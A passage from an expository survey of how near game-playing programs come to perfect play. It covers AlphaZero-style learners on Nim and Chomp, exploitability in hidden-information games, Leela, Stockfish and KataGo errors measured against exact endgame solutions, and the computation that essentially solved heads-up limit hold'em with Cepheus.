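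Two control experiments support this account. Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that stored every position separately, and move choices became about twice as accurate. Then they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the odd-or-even calculation, and the network learned to play perfectly within ten rounds. The second control is weaker evidence because the best strategy in the new game is to take one counter at a time. Zhou and Riis tested one main network design with modest amounts of search, and they do not claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim.

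Similar calculations occasionally matter in chess. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a pawn ending built to imitate a small Nim game. Its policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, but the search found the right move after a few nodes. A program can overcome such an error in its policy network if the search still examines the correct move enough.

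### Games with hidden information

In games with hidden information, how often a player uses each move also matters, and simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces too much rock switches to paper, its copy responds with scissors, and the learner goes back to rock. Researchers therefore built more elaborate training methods with better theoretical guarantees, but they mostly tested them on tiny games or by having the resulting programs play each other.

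For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote fast code to compute exact exploitability in five larger games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces and discover one only by trying to play on top of it. In two of these, called "abrupt", a player who makes a failed attempt loses the turn. Each game has millions of situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. The calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds.

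They trained seven kinds of learner in about 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. Policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that have led to good results, did best. The more elaborate methods failed to beat them, and some were hardly better than having no strategy. One of these, PSRO, finished with an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, in at least half of the 50 settings tried in abrupt Dark Hex.

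The simple methods needed training settings that strongly favored keeping their play random. The best settings were at least five times the defaults in popular software, which may explain why earlier studies found that these methods performed so poorly.

Even good learners fell short of optimal play. Rudolph and colleagues checked one of the policy gradient methods and estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, 0.20 means that the best response would win about 60% of games. Conventional solvers, which store a separate strategy for every situation, got below 0.001 in both games, so the trained player was a few hundred times more exploitable. More training would probably have narrowed the gap, since preliminary runs suggested that exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps.

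Newer work has not moved far beyond games of this size. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same versions of Liar's Dice and abrupt Dark Hex because they are the largest for which its exact calculation was feasible. Progress is uneven even in the smallest games. In *BluffJAX* (2026), after 100 rounds, a neural version of a standard poker-solving method nearly reached equilibrium in three-card Kuhn poker but performed poorly in Leduc poker.

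### When more training closes the gap

The size of the game determines how much computation perfect play requires, at least when training works. Nim shows that a learner can fail even at a small game, so we also need to know whether the network can represent the right strategy and whether it can learn that strategy through training.

A network can represent the rule for winning Nim. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes an untrained network whose weights were set directly from the rule. It never loses from the 448 winning positions with three heaps of up to seven counters. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) shows that the task becomes much easier for a network that also receives the previous position as input. When the opponent has just disturbed a balanced board, the network only has to identify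 what changed and restore the balance. But the paper stresses that a network able to represent a rule will not necessarily learn it.

Results from Chomp, a relative of Nim, show that self-play can fail to teach a network good play that it is able to represent. Players take bites out of a rectangular grid, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, plain AlphaZero played correctly on square boards, where the first player can win by copying the opponent's moves across the diagonal. On a 10×11 board, which has no such shortcut, it chose a correct move only 47% of the time when one existed, and showing it recent positions did not help. When the researchers added a solver's correct moves to the training, the same kind of network played all 60 test games without a mistake.

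Although the corrected player had played flawless games, it still missed 6 of 35 winning moves on 10×11 boards reached by random play, so it was not an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense. What a player learns depends on which positions it meets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* trains networks on games in which they make a random move 30% of the time, which takes them into positions that strong play would avoid. It also labels each position with the best of the network's estimates for the positions one move ahead, instead of the final result of the game, so a later blunder does not automatically cause a won position to be labelled a loss. In Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, these networks estimated results more accurately than AlphaZero's did, without any tree search in training. The share of random moves would need to be high enough to avoid gaps in what the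 networks learn without wasting training on irrelevant positions.

Solver labels helped less in Connect Four than in Chomp. The player's agreement with the solver rose from 78.5% to 84.9%, but it still made at least one mistake in every game.

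## Chess and Go endgames with exact solutions

Two perfect players would get the same result in every game of chess or Go, because the starting position has a single value. When a strong program plays itself, the results vary. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) conclude from this in *On the Road to Perfection?* that even the best programs of the AlphaZero type make mistakes. Nobody can count the mistakes in a full game, because that requires the exact value of every position, but exact values are known for some endgames in both games. Müller's group at the University of Alberta has used them to test Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish and the Go program KataGo.

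### Chess tablebases

A tablebase is a database with the exact result of every position with few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate, as the checkers team did from its one-piece positions. Chess has an extra difficulty because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board turns into another piece, so the computer needs the values of every ending that a promotion could lead to. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, explains that the computer solves endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, then those with two. A single eight-piece ending (counting the kings), rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, depends on 175 others. If pawns could only become queens, it would depend on 8, but some positions would get the wrong value because the right move is occasionally to promote to a weaker piece.

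Complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ of them. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight pieces, and Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece tablebase soon. It now offers a partial one for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in real games.

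The tables can settle positions that human analysts struggled to solve. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black's only drawing move on move 66 was to put his bishop in the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and anyone can now look it up. *Learning to Play* notes that correct endgame play sometimes looks highly artificial.

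### Exact solutions in Go

Chess gets simpler as pieces leave the board, but Go players keep adding stones, so Go has no small set of final positions to work back from. Late in a Go game, however, walls of stones that can no longer be captured may divide the board into separate regions, and a move in one region has no effect on the others.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes a solver by Müller that takes advantage of this. The solver first finds the stones and territory that are safe whatever the opponent does, then searches each remaining area as a small game of its own. This search has to include lines in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may have played elsewhere in between.

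The solver next calculates each move's incentive, which is how much the move would improve the position of the player who makes it. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, that move is optimal and no more search is needed. Some incentives cannot be ranked because which is better depends on the rest of the board. For example, a move that gains one point immediately may be better or worse than one that threatens to gain five. The solver then searches the whole board, but only among the moves it could not rank.

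If the board is split into ten regions with 100 local positions each, the solver has to examine 1,000 positions instead of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. It can solve problems that last more than 60 moves, but only when safe stones seal off the regions, so it doesn't help in an ordinary middle game.

### Leela Chess Zero in three- and four-piece endings

Haque and colleagues define a mistake as a move that changes the result under perfect play, by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out lost positions and those in which every legal move leads to the same result, so Leela could make a mistake in every position they tested.

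A slow win counts as correct, but in chess a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program could therefore preserve a winning position on every move, make no progress, and still draw. Haque and colleagues did not establish how often this would happen.

They tested all such positions in three endings with three pieces and six endings with four. In the four-piece endings, each side has a king and one other piece, and each side can win from some positions. A weak network, rated 1717, had received only 60 updates since starting from random play. A strong one, rated 3062, was the best of its series in May 2021. The table combines their four-piece counts with further results from *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis that extends the paper.

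| Ending | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
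| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 |

Without search, the weak network chose a wrong move in 10% of positions and the strong network in 0.23%. With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions at 400 simulations and one in about 230,000 at 1,600 simulations. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with search.

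Search could not make up for poor training. With 1,600 simulations per move, the weak network still made about 80,000 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

Some groups of positions are much harder than average. A queen usually beats a rook, and only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws. Without search, the strong network erred in 2% of those draws and 0.15% of the won positions. With 400 simulations, its error rate in the draws fell to 0.03%.

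Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by their distance from checkmate, defined as the length of the shortest win for won positions and the longest a player could survive after a losing move for drawn ones. Without search, the network's error rate was highest at the distances with the fewest positions, even when checkmate was close. Few such positions may have appeared in the training data, but Haque and colleagues did not count them. This explanation would fit Neumann and Gros's finding that Connect Four networks evaluate rare positions less accurately.

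Haque also tested a random 1% of the positions with queen and rook against queen, a five-piece ending that is hard for people. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 1.9% of these positions and in 5.2% of the drawn ones. With 1,600 simulations, these error rates fell to 0.028% and 0.105%. The overall error rate with search was still about 65 times the 0.0004% found with one fewer piece. But Haque chose this ending partly for its difficulty, so we can't use the increase to estimate how often Leela makes mistakes with twenty pieces on the board.

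### A correct first choice that search overturned

Search usually corrected the network's mistakes but occasionally replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4 and only draws by moving the king to b3.

The policy network gave the winning pawn push a probability of 35.6%, slightly more than the 34.8% it gave the king move. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the network estimated the result at 0.11 after the pawn push and 0.15 after the king move, so it rated both moves close to a draw and the wrong one slightly higher. As the search runs more simulations, it gives more weight to the average of these estimates and less to the policy network's probabilities. Leela therefore chose the king move with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

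The pawn push wins because it lets White capture Black's new queen on the ninth move. Both pawns run to the end of the board and become queens, White's first. White then gives three checks in a row. On the last one, the black queen is behind the king on the same line, so when the king steps aside, White takes the queen. Leela's estimates along the way stayed near zero until that final check, when they jumped above 0.99. The search reached these positions after about 2,200 simulations, and from 2,700 onwards Leela played the pawn push.

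Haque found an error that took more search to correct in an endgame with queen and rook against queen. Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw, and did not return to a winning move until simulation 80,187. In training, Leela used 800 simulations per move. A larger search helps on average, but the move it leads to is not always better than the one it replaces.

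### From errors per move to errors per game

A small error rate per move can become a large one over a whole ending. Suppose that Leela, without search, has to defend a drawn queen-against-rook ending for 40 moves, and that it has a 2% chance of a losing mistake on each of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making none is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

so it loses the draw in about 55% of such endings. At the 0.03% error rate it had with 400 simulations, the figure is only about 1.2%.

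A program's errors on different moves are unlikely to be independent, since consecutive positions in an ending are similar and a network that misjudges one will often misjudge the next. At one extreme, a program that got one move wrong in an ending would get every move wrong, and it would lose the draw in only 2% of endings. At the other, it would never make more than one mistake in an ending, and it would lose the draw in 80% of them (40 × 2%). The average error rate alone isn't enough to determine where in this range a program falls.

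The calculation also treats the 40 positions as a random sample of drawn positions, but a player with a tablebase could steer the game toward positions that Leela handles badly.

### Stockfish and Leela compared

Stockfish works differently from Leela. Its search relies on a small, fast network that scores positions and does not propose moves. In 2023, Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29 on four endings with three pieces, seven with four and six with five, using a 1% sample for the five-piece endings. Their main results are for both programs without search:

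| | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| Mistakes in drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Draws with queen against rook | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Draws with bishop and knight against pawn | 7.5% | 3.55% |

Leela did better than Stockfish in most of the four-piece endings but worse in most of the five-piece ones. Stockfish also made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as missing the chance to take a pawn it was attacking. With queen and rook against a lone pawn, it went wrong in only 0.26% of won positions, but White was already attacking the pawn in 87% of those mistakes.

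These numbers are weak evidence of how well either program plays at full strength. Comparing the programs without search is particularly unfair to Stockfish, which uses a simple network so that it can search quickly. Sadmine and colleagues also set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed. That is about the level of a human world champion and far below Stockfish's full strength. According to Haque, Stockfish is designed to sometimes pick weaker moves at its lower skill levels, so this handicap may have caused some of the mistakes.

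Leela's error rates were higher in the later study than in the earlier one. In drawn queen-against-rook positions, its error rate was 4.6%, compared with 2% for the strong network in the earlier study. With queen against queen, it was about 1%, compared with 0.15%. The two studies used different networks and filtered their positions differently, so none of these rates applies to Leela in general.

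Sadmine and colleagues then gave both programs 400 nodes of search in four groups of positions where their results had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead.

### KataGo and the half-point endgames

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and uses an improved version of AlphaZero's method. Husna and Müller tested it on 22 endgame problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in every problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. Most of the problems have only one or two winning moves.

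They also used versions of the same problems with clearer walls between the regions, so that the solver could analyse them. From these they made two larger sets, one of 126 positions from games in which the solver played perfectly for both sides, and one of 371 positions from simplified parts of one large problem. The table gives the share of moves that kept the best result, averaged over five runs with a strong network.

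| Test positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo did much better on the two larger sets, but they are much easier. Many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, and the perfect games get simpler as they approach the end.

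Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network's accuracy improved steadily, to about 60% on the original and modified problems. Surprisingly, the strong network's accuracy rose and then fell. Each problem in a set of 22 counts for 4.5 percentage points, and KataGo's choices varied between runs, so the exact shape of the curve may not be meaningful. Still, a thousand times more search did not bring the strong network close to solving the set. Husna and Müller suspect that in several positions KataGo found the right move partly by chance.

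In the original version of Go endgame problem C.3, only one move wins. KataGo's policy network gave that move a probability of about 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Husna and Müller ran the search past 200,000 visits, but it never settled on the winning move. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at about one third, although White has a forced win.

In the modified version of problem C.11, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later abandoned it for a losing one. It rated both moves highly, so more visits could not reliably separate them. In the chess example, the search likewise had to rely on poor estimates until it reached a position the network could evaluate accurately, but in these Go problems it apparently never reached one. Husna and Müller report that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, where several moves have nearly the same value,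 and that it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

KataGo also had trouble finding the most valuable move when several moves would win. In positions from the perfect games where one incentive was clearly best, it preserved the result 97.6% of the time with 100 visits but chose a move with the best incentive only 85% of the time. Against an opponent who makes no mistakes, a weaker move that preserves the win does not itself change the result, but it may leave a smaller margin for later mistakes.

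Husna and Müller then had KataGo play matches against the solver from won positions in the perfect games. KataGo won 90.8% of the games in which it had the winning side. The slides for a talk on this research, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* by Haque, Husna and colleagues, give the result as 109 wins out of 120. The solver won all 120 games when it had the winning side. The slides list KataGo's search as 100 visits per move, but the paper lists 500.

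KataGo's errors added up over successive moves. It chose a correct move in 98.3% of the positions from these games when tested one move at a time, but lost about 9% of the games it could have won when it had to play to the end. If each move had an independent 1.7% chance of error, the loss rate would reach 9% after between five and six moves (0.983⁵ ≈ 0.92 and 0.983⁶ ≈ 0.90). However, the starting positions came from only nine original problems, so many of them lie on the same line of play, and one difficult position may have caused several of the losses.

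### Rare positions and current engines

Haque, Husna and colleagues conclude in their slides that AlphaZero-type programs are clearly not close to perfect play. The tests prove that the programs make mistakes, but whether they are close to perfect depends on the positions. One mistake in 230,000 four-piece chess positions is very close to perfect play, while missing a quarter of the Go problems is not.

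Neither set of positions resembles those in ordinary games. The Go problems come from a book written to demonstrate a mathematical theory, with a margin of half a point and several moves of almost equal value. In a game that KataGo is winning by ten points, the same errors would not change the result. In the chess tests, every position counts equally, however unlikely it is to come up. A participant in *Tablebase suggestion*, a 2026 discussion on a computer chess forum, points out that the best move in a random position is often a capture, whereas in real games the pieces usually defend each other. This may make random positions easier, but they also include strange arrangements that never appear in a network's training, which makes them harder. We don't know which effect is larger.

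In chess, an engine can also avoid these mistakes by looking up the position in a table of exact results. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, describes how Stockfish works with the most widely used tables. When the position on the board is in the tables, Stockfish discards every move that would worsen the result under the fifty-move rule and searches only the rest. When the board has too many pieces for the tables, Stockfish still consults them for positions it reaches during the search. The Alberta tests measured the networks and searches of Leela and Stockfish without any tables. KataGo has no comparable database for the endings of ordinary Go games.

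Tablebase lookups give some evidence about newer engines. If Stockfish often spoiled results in simple endings, a copy with tablebases should beat a copy without them. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from Stockfish's developers, shows that tables for up to six pieces added about 20 Elo points to a development version of Stockfish 10 in very fast games, and about 11 in games with six times as much time. For Stockfish 15, the Chess Programming Wiki lists a gain of only 2.7 points.

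The gain has since become too small to measure reliably in fast games. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) reported that Stockfish 17.1 without tables scored 49.8% over 50,000 games against a copy with them, which made it 1.26 points weaker, with a margin of error of 1.46. Uski's *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* reported a difference of 1.77 points, with a margin of 1.53, in a slower test of 38,184 games. According to a reply, that test used six-piece tables despite the title.

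Stockfish's remaining mistakes with six or fewer pieces now rarely decide games against a nearly identical opponent. This doesn't show how many such mistakes it makes, partly because many games are decided before so few pieces remain. Another forum member, Jörg Oster, wondered whether the lopsided openings in the 50,000-game test had hidden some of the benefit. A copy without tables may also fail to punish the mistakes it makes possible, and looking up positions on a disk takes time that the engine could spend searching. An ending that came up once in ten thousand games would hardly affect Stockfish's score in these tests, even if Stockfish always misplayed it.

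## Limit hold'em, where exploitability is computed exactly

The endgame tests measure the quality of single moves in positions that may never come up in a real game. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, researchers can instead compute exactly how much a whole program would lose per hand to its best response. In the much larger no-limit game, where players choose the size of their bets, they can only compute a lower bound on this loss.

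"Heads-up" means that two people play, and "limit" means that the rules fix the size of every bet. Before the deal, one player makes a small forced bet and the other makes one twice as large, called the big blind. Each player then receives two private cards. The game has four rounds of betting. Three public cards appear before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold, call or raise, and the rules cap the number of raises. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

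Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. A strong professional hopes to win at least 50 mbb/h.

### How the best response became computable

An opponent playing the best response knows the program's whole strategy but cannot see its cards, so at each decision the opponent must consider every hand the program might hold, weighted by how likely the program was to play that hand this way so far. The game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, counting both players' cards, and the standard method would take about ten years to visit them all at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes four changes that cut the time to about a day.

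Johanson and colleagues first changed the calculation to walk through the tree of public events, which contains only the bets and the public cards. At each point, the calculation keeps a list of probabilities, one for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program might hold. The program's choices don't depend on its opponent's hidden cards, so the same list works for every hand the opponent might have, whereas the standard method looks up the probabilities again for each hand. They estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

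They also found a quicker way to compare hands once all five public cards are out. Each player then has 1,081 possible hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. If the hands are sorted by strength, one pass through the list is enough, with running totals for the probability that the other player holds something weaker or stronger. Two players cannot hold the same card, so the calculation subtracts all opposing hands that contain either of one's own cards, then adds back the hand containing both, which it has subtracted twice. The result is identical and takes about an eighth of the time.

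Suits are interchangeable until the public cards make one of them matter, so equivalent deals can be treated as one, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, play after the first betting round splits into 24,570 separate problems, counting both seats, which different processors can solve at the same time. Each problem took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 processor-days per strategy, or just over a day on 72 processors.

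### Winning programs that were far from equilibrium

Johanson and colleagues then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with help from the people who wrote them. The table also shows how each program did against Rockhopper, which finished first.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Share of the cost of always folding |
|---|---|---|---|
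| Hyperborean (IRO) | −3 | 135 | 18% |
| Hyperborean (TBR) | −1 | 141 | 19% |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 | 32% |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 | 40% |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 | 42% |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 | 53% |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 | 56% |

The winner barely beat the two versions of Hyperborean and was more than twice as exploitable as either. PULPO would have lost more than half as much to its best response as a player who always folds, yet it won that year's other event, which rewarded taking the most money from the whole field. It was designed to accept high exploitability in return for larger winnings from weak opponents.

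The University of Alberta's program Polaris is the clearest case because it had beaten people. In 2008 it played six 500-hand matches against a team of professionals who specialised in limit hold'em. In each match, two professionals played separate copies of Polaris with the same cards but in opposite seats, which cancels some of the luck. Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one.

Polaris's average lead in the six matches was about 33 mbb/h, roughly what luck alone could produce over so few hands. Johanson later reanalysed five of them with a method that uses knowledge of Polaris's strategy to remove more of the luck. By this estimate, Polaris had the advantage in four, significantly so in three, and its average lead across the five was about 61 mbb/h.

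Polaris switched between five fixed strategies, whose exploitabilities ranged from 227 to 264 mbb/h, or 30% to 35% of what a player loses by always folding. It beat specialists by perhaps 60 mbb/h, but could have lost about four times that much to an opponent who knew which strategy it was using. Johanson calls Polaris "shockingly exploitable by human standards". Nobody has computed a best response to Polaris as a whole, including its rule for switching, and Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent without a copy of a program's strategy could win anything close to its full exploitability. The professionals' exploitability is also unknown, because a person can't provide a complete strategy to measure.

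### Counterfactual regret minimization

From 2007 on, the Alberta programs used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). In CFR, two strategies play each other repeatedly, and the method changes both after each iteration. Regret is how much better a player would have done by always using the best single alternative. CFR keeps a separate regret total for each action at each decision point.

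Suppose a player has to fold, call or raise, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. Folding loses the 4 chips she has already put in. Against the opponent's current strategy, calling wins 1 chip on average and raising wins 3. Her mixture earns 0 on average, so her regret for not always raising is 3. In the next iteration she chooses only among the actions with positive total regret, with probabilities proportional to those totals. By then the opponent has adapted, and raising loses chips on average.

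| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average result | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Regret (mixture earns 0) | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Iteration 2: probability | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average result | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Regret (mixture earns −1) | −3 | +3 | −1 |
| Total regret | −7 | +4 | +2 |
| Iteration 3: probability | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The full method also weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to this decision if the player tried to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The example assumes that this weight is 1 both times. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at her decision points. CFR can therefore work on each decision separately, without listing the enormous number of complete strategies.

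The link to exploitability takes only a few lines. Let s̄ and t̄ be the two players' average strategies over all iterations, and let ū be the first player's average result. The average regrets are

R₁ = maxₛ u(s, t̄) − ū

R₂ = ū − minₜ u(s̄, t)

Adding them cancels ū and leaves the best response's winnings in one seat plus its winnings in the other. Half of that sum is the exploitability of the average strategies, so

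exploitability = ½ × (R₁ + R₂)

If both regrets shrink to zero, so does exploitability. Zinkevich and colleagues show that the regrets shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so halving the bound on the error takes four times as many iterations. In practice the error is usually far below this bound.

### Solving a simplified game too well

The real game was too large for CFR in 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues solved an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands. They sorted the private hands by strength into ten equal groups and split each group into ten whenever new public cards appeared. This left 57 million decision points. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, opponents confined to the same abstraction could exploit the strategy for only 2.2 mbb/h.

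They warned that an opponent outside the abstraction might do better. The best response calculation later showed that the Alberta group's 2007 competition entry, a version of Hyperborean also built with CFR, was exploitable for 298 mbb/h in the real game.

A finer abstraction was the obvious remedy, but it was not guaranteed to help. Waugh and others had found examples in a toy poker game where splitting the groups more finely made the resulting strategy much more exploitable. In limit hold'em, however, Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four ways of grouping hands they tried, although the gains diminished.

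Solving the same abstraction more exactly did cause harm. In two abstractions of equal size, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly over billions of iterations, even as exploitability within the abstraction kept falling. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. A likely reason is that both players in the abstraction confuse the same hands, so each strategy is tuned to an opponent with a limitation that real opponents don't have.

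Another result suggests that an abstraction can express strategies less exploitable than its equilibrium. Some of Polaris's strategies came from games with altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning, which the researchers had added to make play more aggressive. They expected this to make the strategies more exploitable, but the strategy with the bonus was exploitable for 227 mbb/h, compared with 235 for the ordinary equilibrium of the same abstraction.

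In 2012 the Alberta group got around the problem with a method called CFR-BR, which Johanson's thesis describes. One player is confined to the abstraction while the other plays a best response in the real game. A best response never has positive regret, so the same argument shows that the confined player approaches the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows. With the abstraction Hyperborean had used in 2011, CFR-BR reduced exploitability from 106 to 37 mbb/h. About two thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability therefore came from training against an opponent confined to the abstraction, and at most the remaining third came from the coarseness of the abstraction.

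### Cepheus

CFR-BR was still not enough to solve the game. Its exploitability fell so slowly as the abstraction grew that Johanson expected it to reach 1 mbb/h only when the abstraction was as large as the real game. Another method saved memory by solving the game in pieces, but it needed too much computation.

Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland, solved this by changing how CFR treats negative regret. In the example above, folding has a total of −7 after two iterations, so it would have to outperform the player's mixture by more than 7 chips in total before she tried it again. His version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the player tries an action again as soon as it does better than her current mixture. CFR+ also updates every decision point in each iteration, while most versions of CFR update only a random sample. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015),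 Tammelin, Burch and colleagues ran both methods on random games with a thousand strategies per player. CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.001 in 83 iterations, while CFR needed 510.

Memory was the other obstacle. Even with equivalent suits merged, the game has 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, and storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. Tammelin and colleagues rounded these values to integers and sorted the hands so that similar ones were adjacent. A program could then predict most values from their neighbours and store only the errors, which compressed to 10.9 terabytes.

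The computation ran on 200 machines with 4,800 processor cores. It completed 1,579 iterations of about an hour each in 68.5 days and used 900 core-years of processor time. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced the result in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015). Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h, about 0.13% of what a player loses by always folding.

The calculation also shows that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h to the dealer, which proves that the dealer has a considerable advantage. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/h on average as the dealer and loses at most 89.7 in the other seat.

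Tammelin and colleagues proved that a weighted average of CFR+'s strategies from all iterations converges. Cepheus instead plays the strategy from the last iteration, because it was less exploitable than the average. The lack of a proof for this strategy does not matter much, since the researchers computed the best response to it directly.

### What "essentially solved" claims

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved", using "weakly" in the same sense as in checkers. A strong solution would not have a clear meaning in poker, because the value of a later position depends on which hands the players are likely to hold, and that depends on the strategies they used to get there.

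"Essentially" refers to the remaining error of 0.986 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays the best response without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a winning rate would need to exceed

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

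to stand out from luck at the usual 95% level. This is slightly more than Cepheus's exploitability, and they set 1 mbb/h as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved.

A lifetime of play could reveal the error, but the claim is only that the perfect opponent couldn't count on passing the 95% test. Over those 70 years, she would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. Under the same assumptions, she would finish ahead in about 94% of lifetimes and win enough to pass the test in about 46%.

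The threshold also assumes that hands are played at human speed and that results are measured by adding up winnings. Two computers could play 61 million hands far sooner. The method Johanson used on the Polaris matches cut the standard deviation to about a fifth. A similar reduction here would cut the number of hands needed by a factor of about 25, to less than three years of play. Cepheus is not an exact solution, and the best response calculation measures how far it falls short, but an error of one thousandth of a big blind per hand is negligible for any practical purpose in a match.

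### Earlier programs against Cepheus

Cepheus let researchers test how well a match against a nearly perfect opponent reveals exploitability in a full-sized game. In an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) had Cepheus play two million hands against each of eight earlier Alberta programs. The results have margins of error between 2 and 3 mbb/h.

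| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) | Loss as a share of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 | 9% |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 | 8% |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 | 4% |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 | 8% |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 | 8% |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 | 25% |

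Most of these programs lost less than a tenth of what a best response would have won from them. In the small games that Timbers and colleagues studied, the shares were 30% and 87%. Most of what a best response could win from the hold'em programs evidently comes from errors that an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit.

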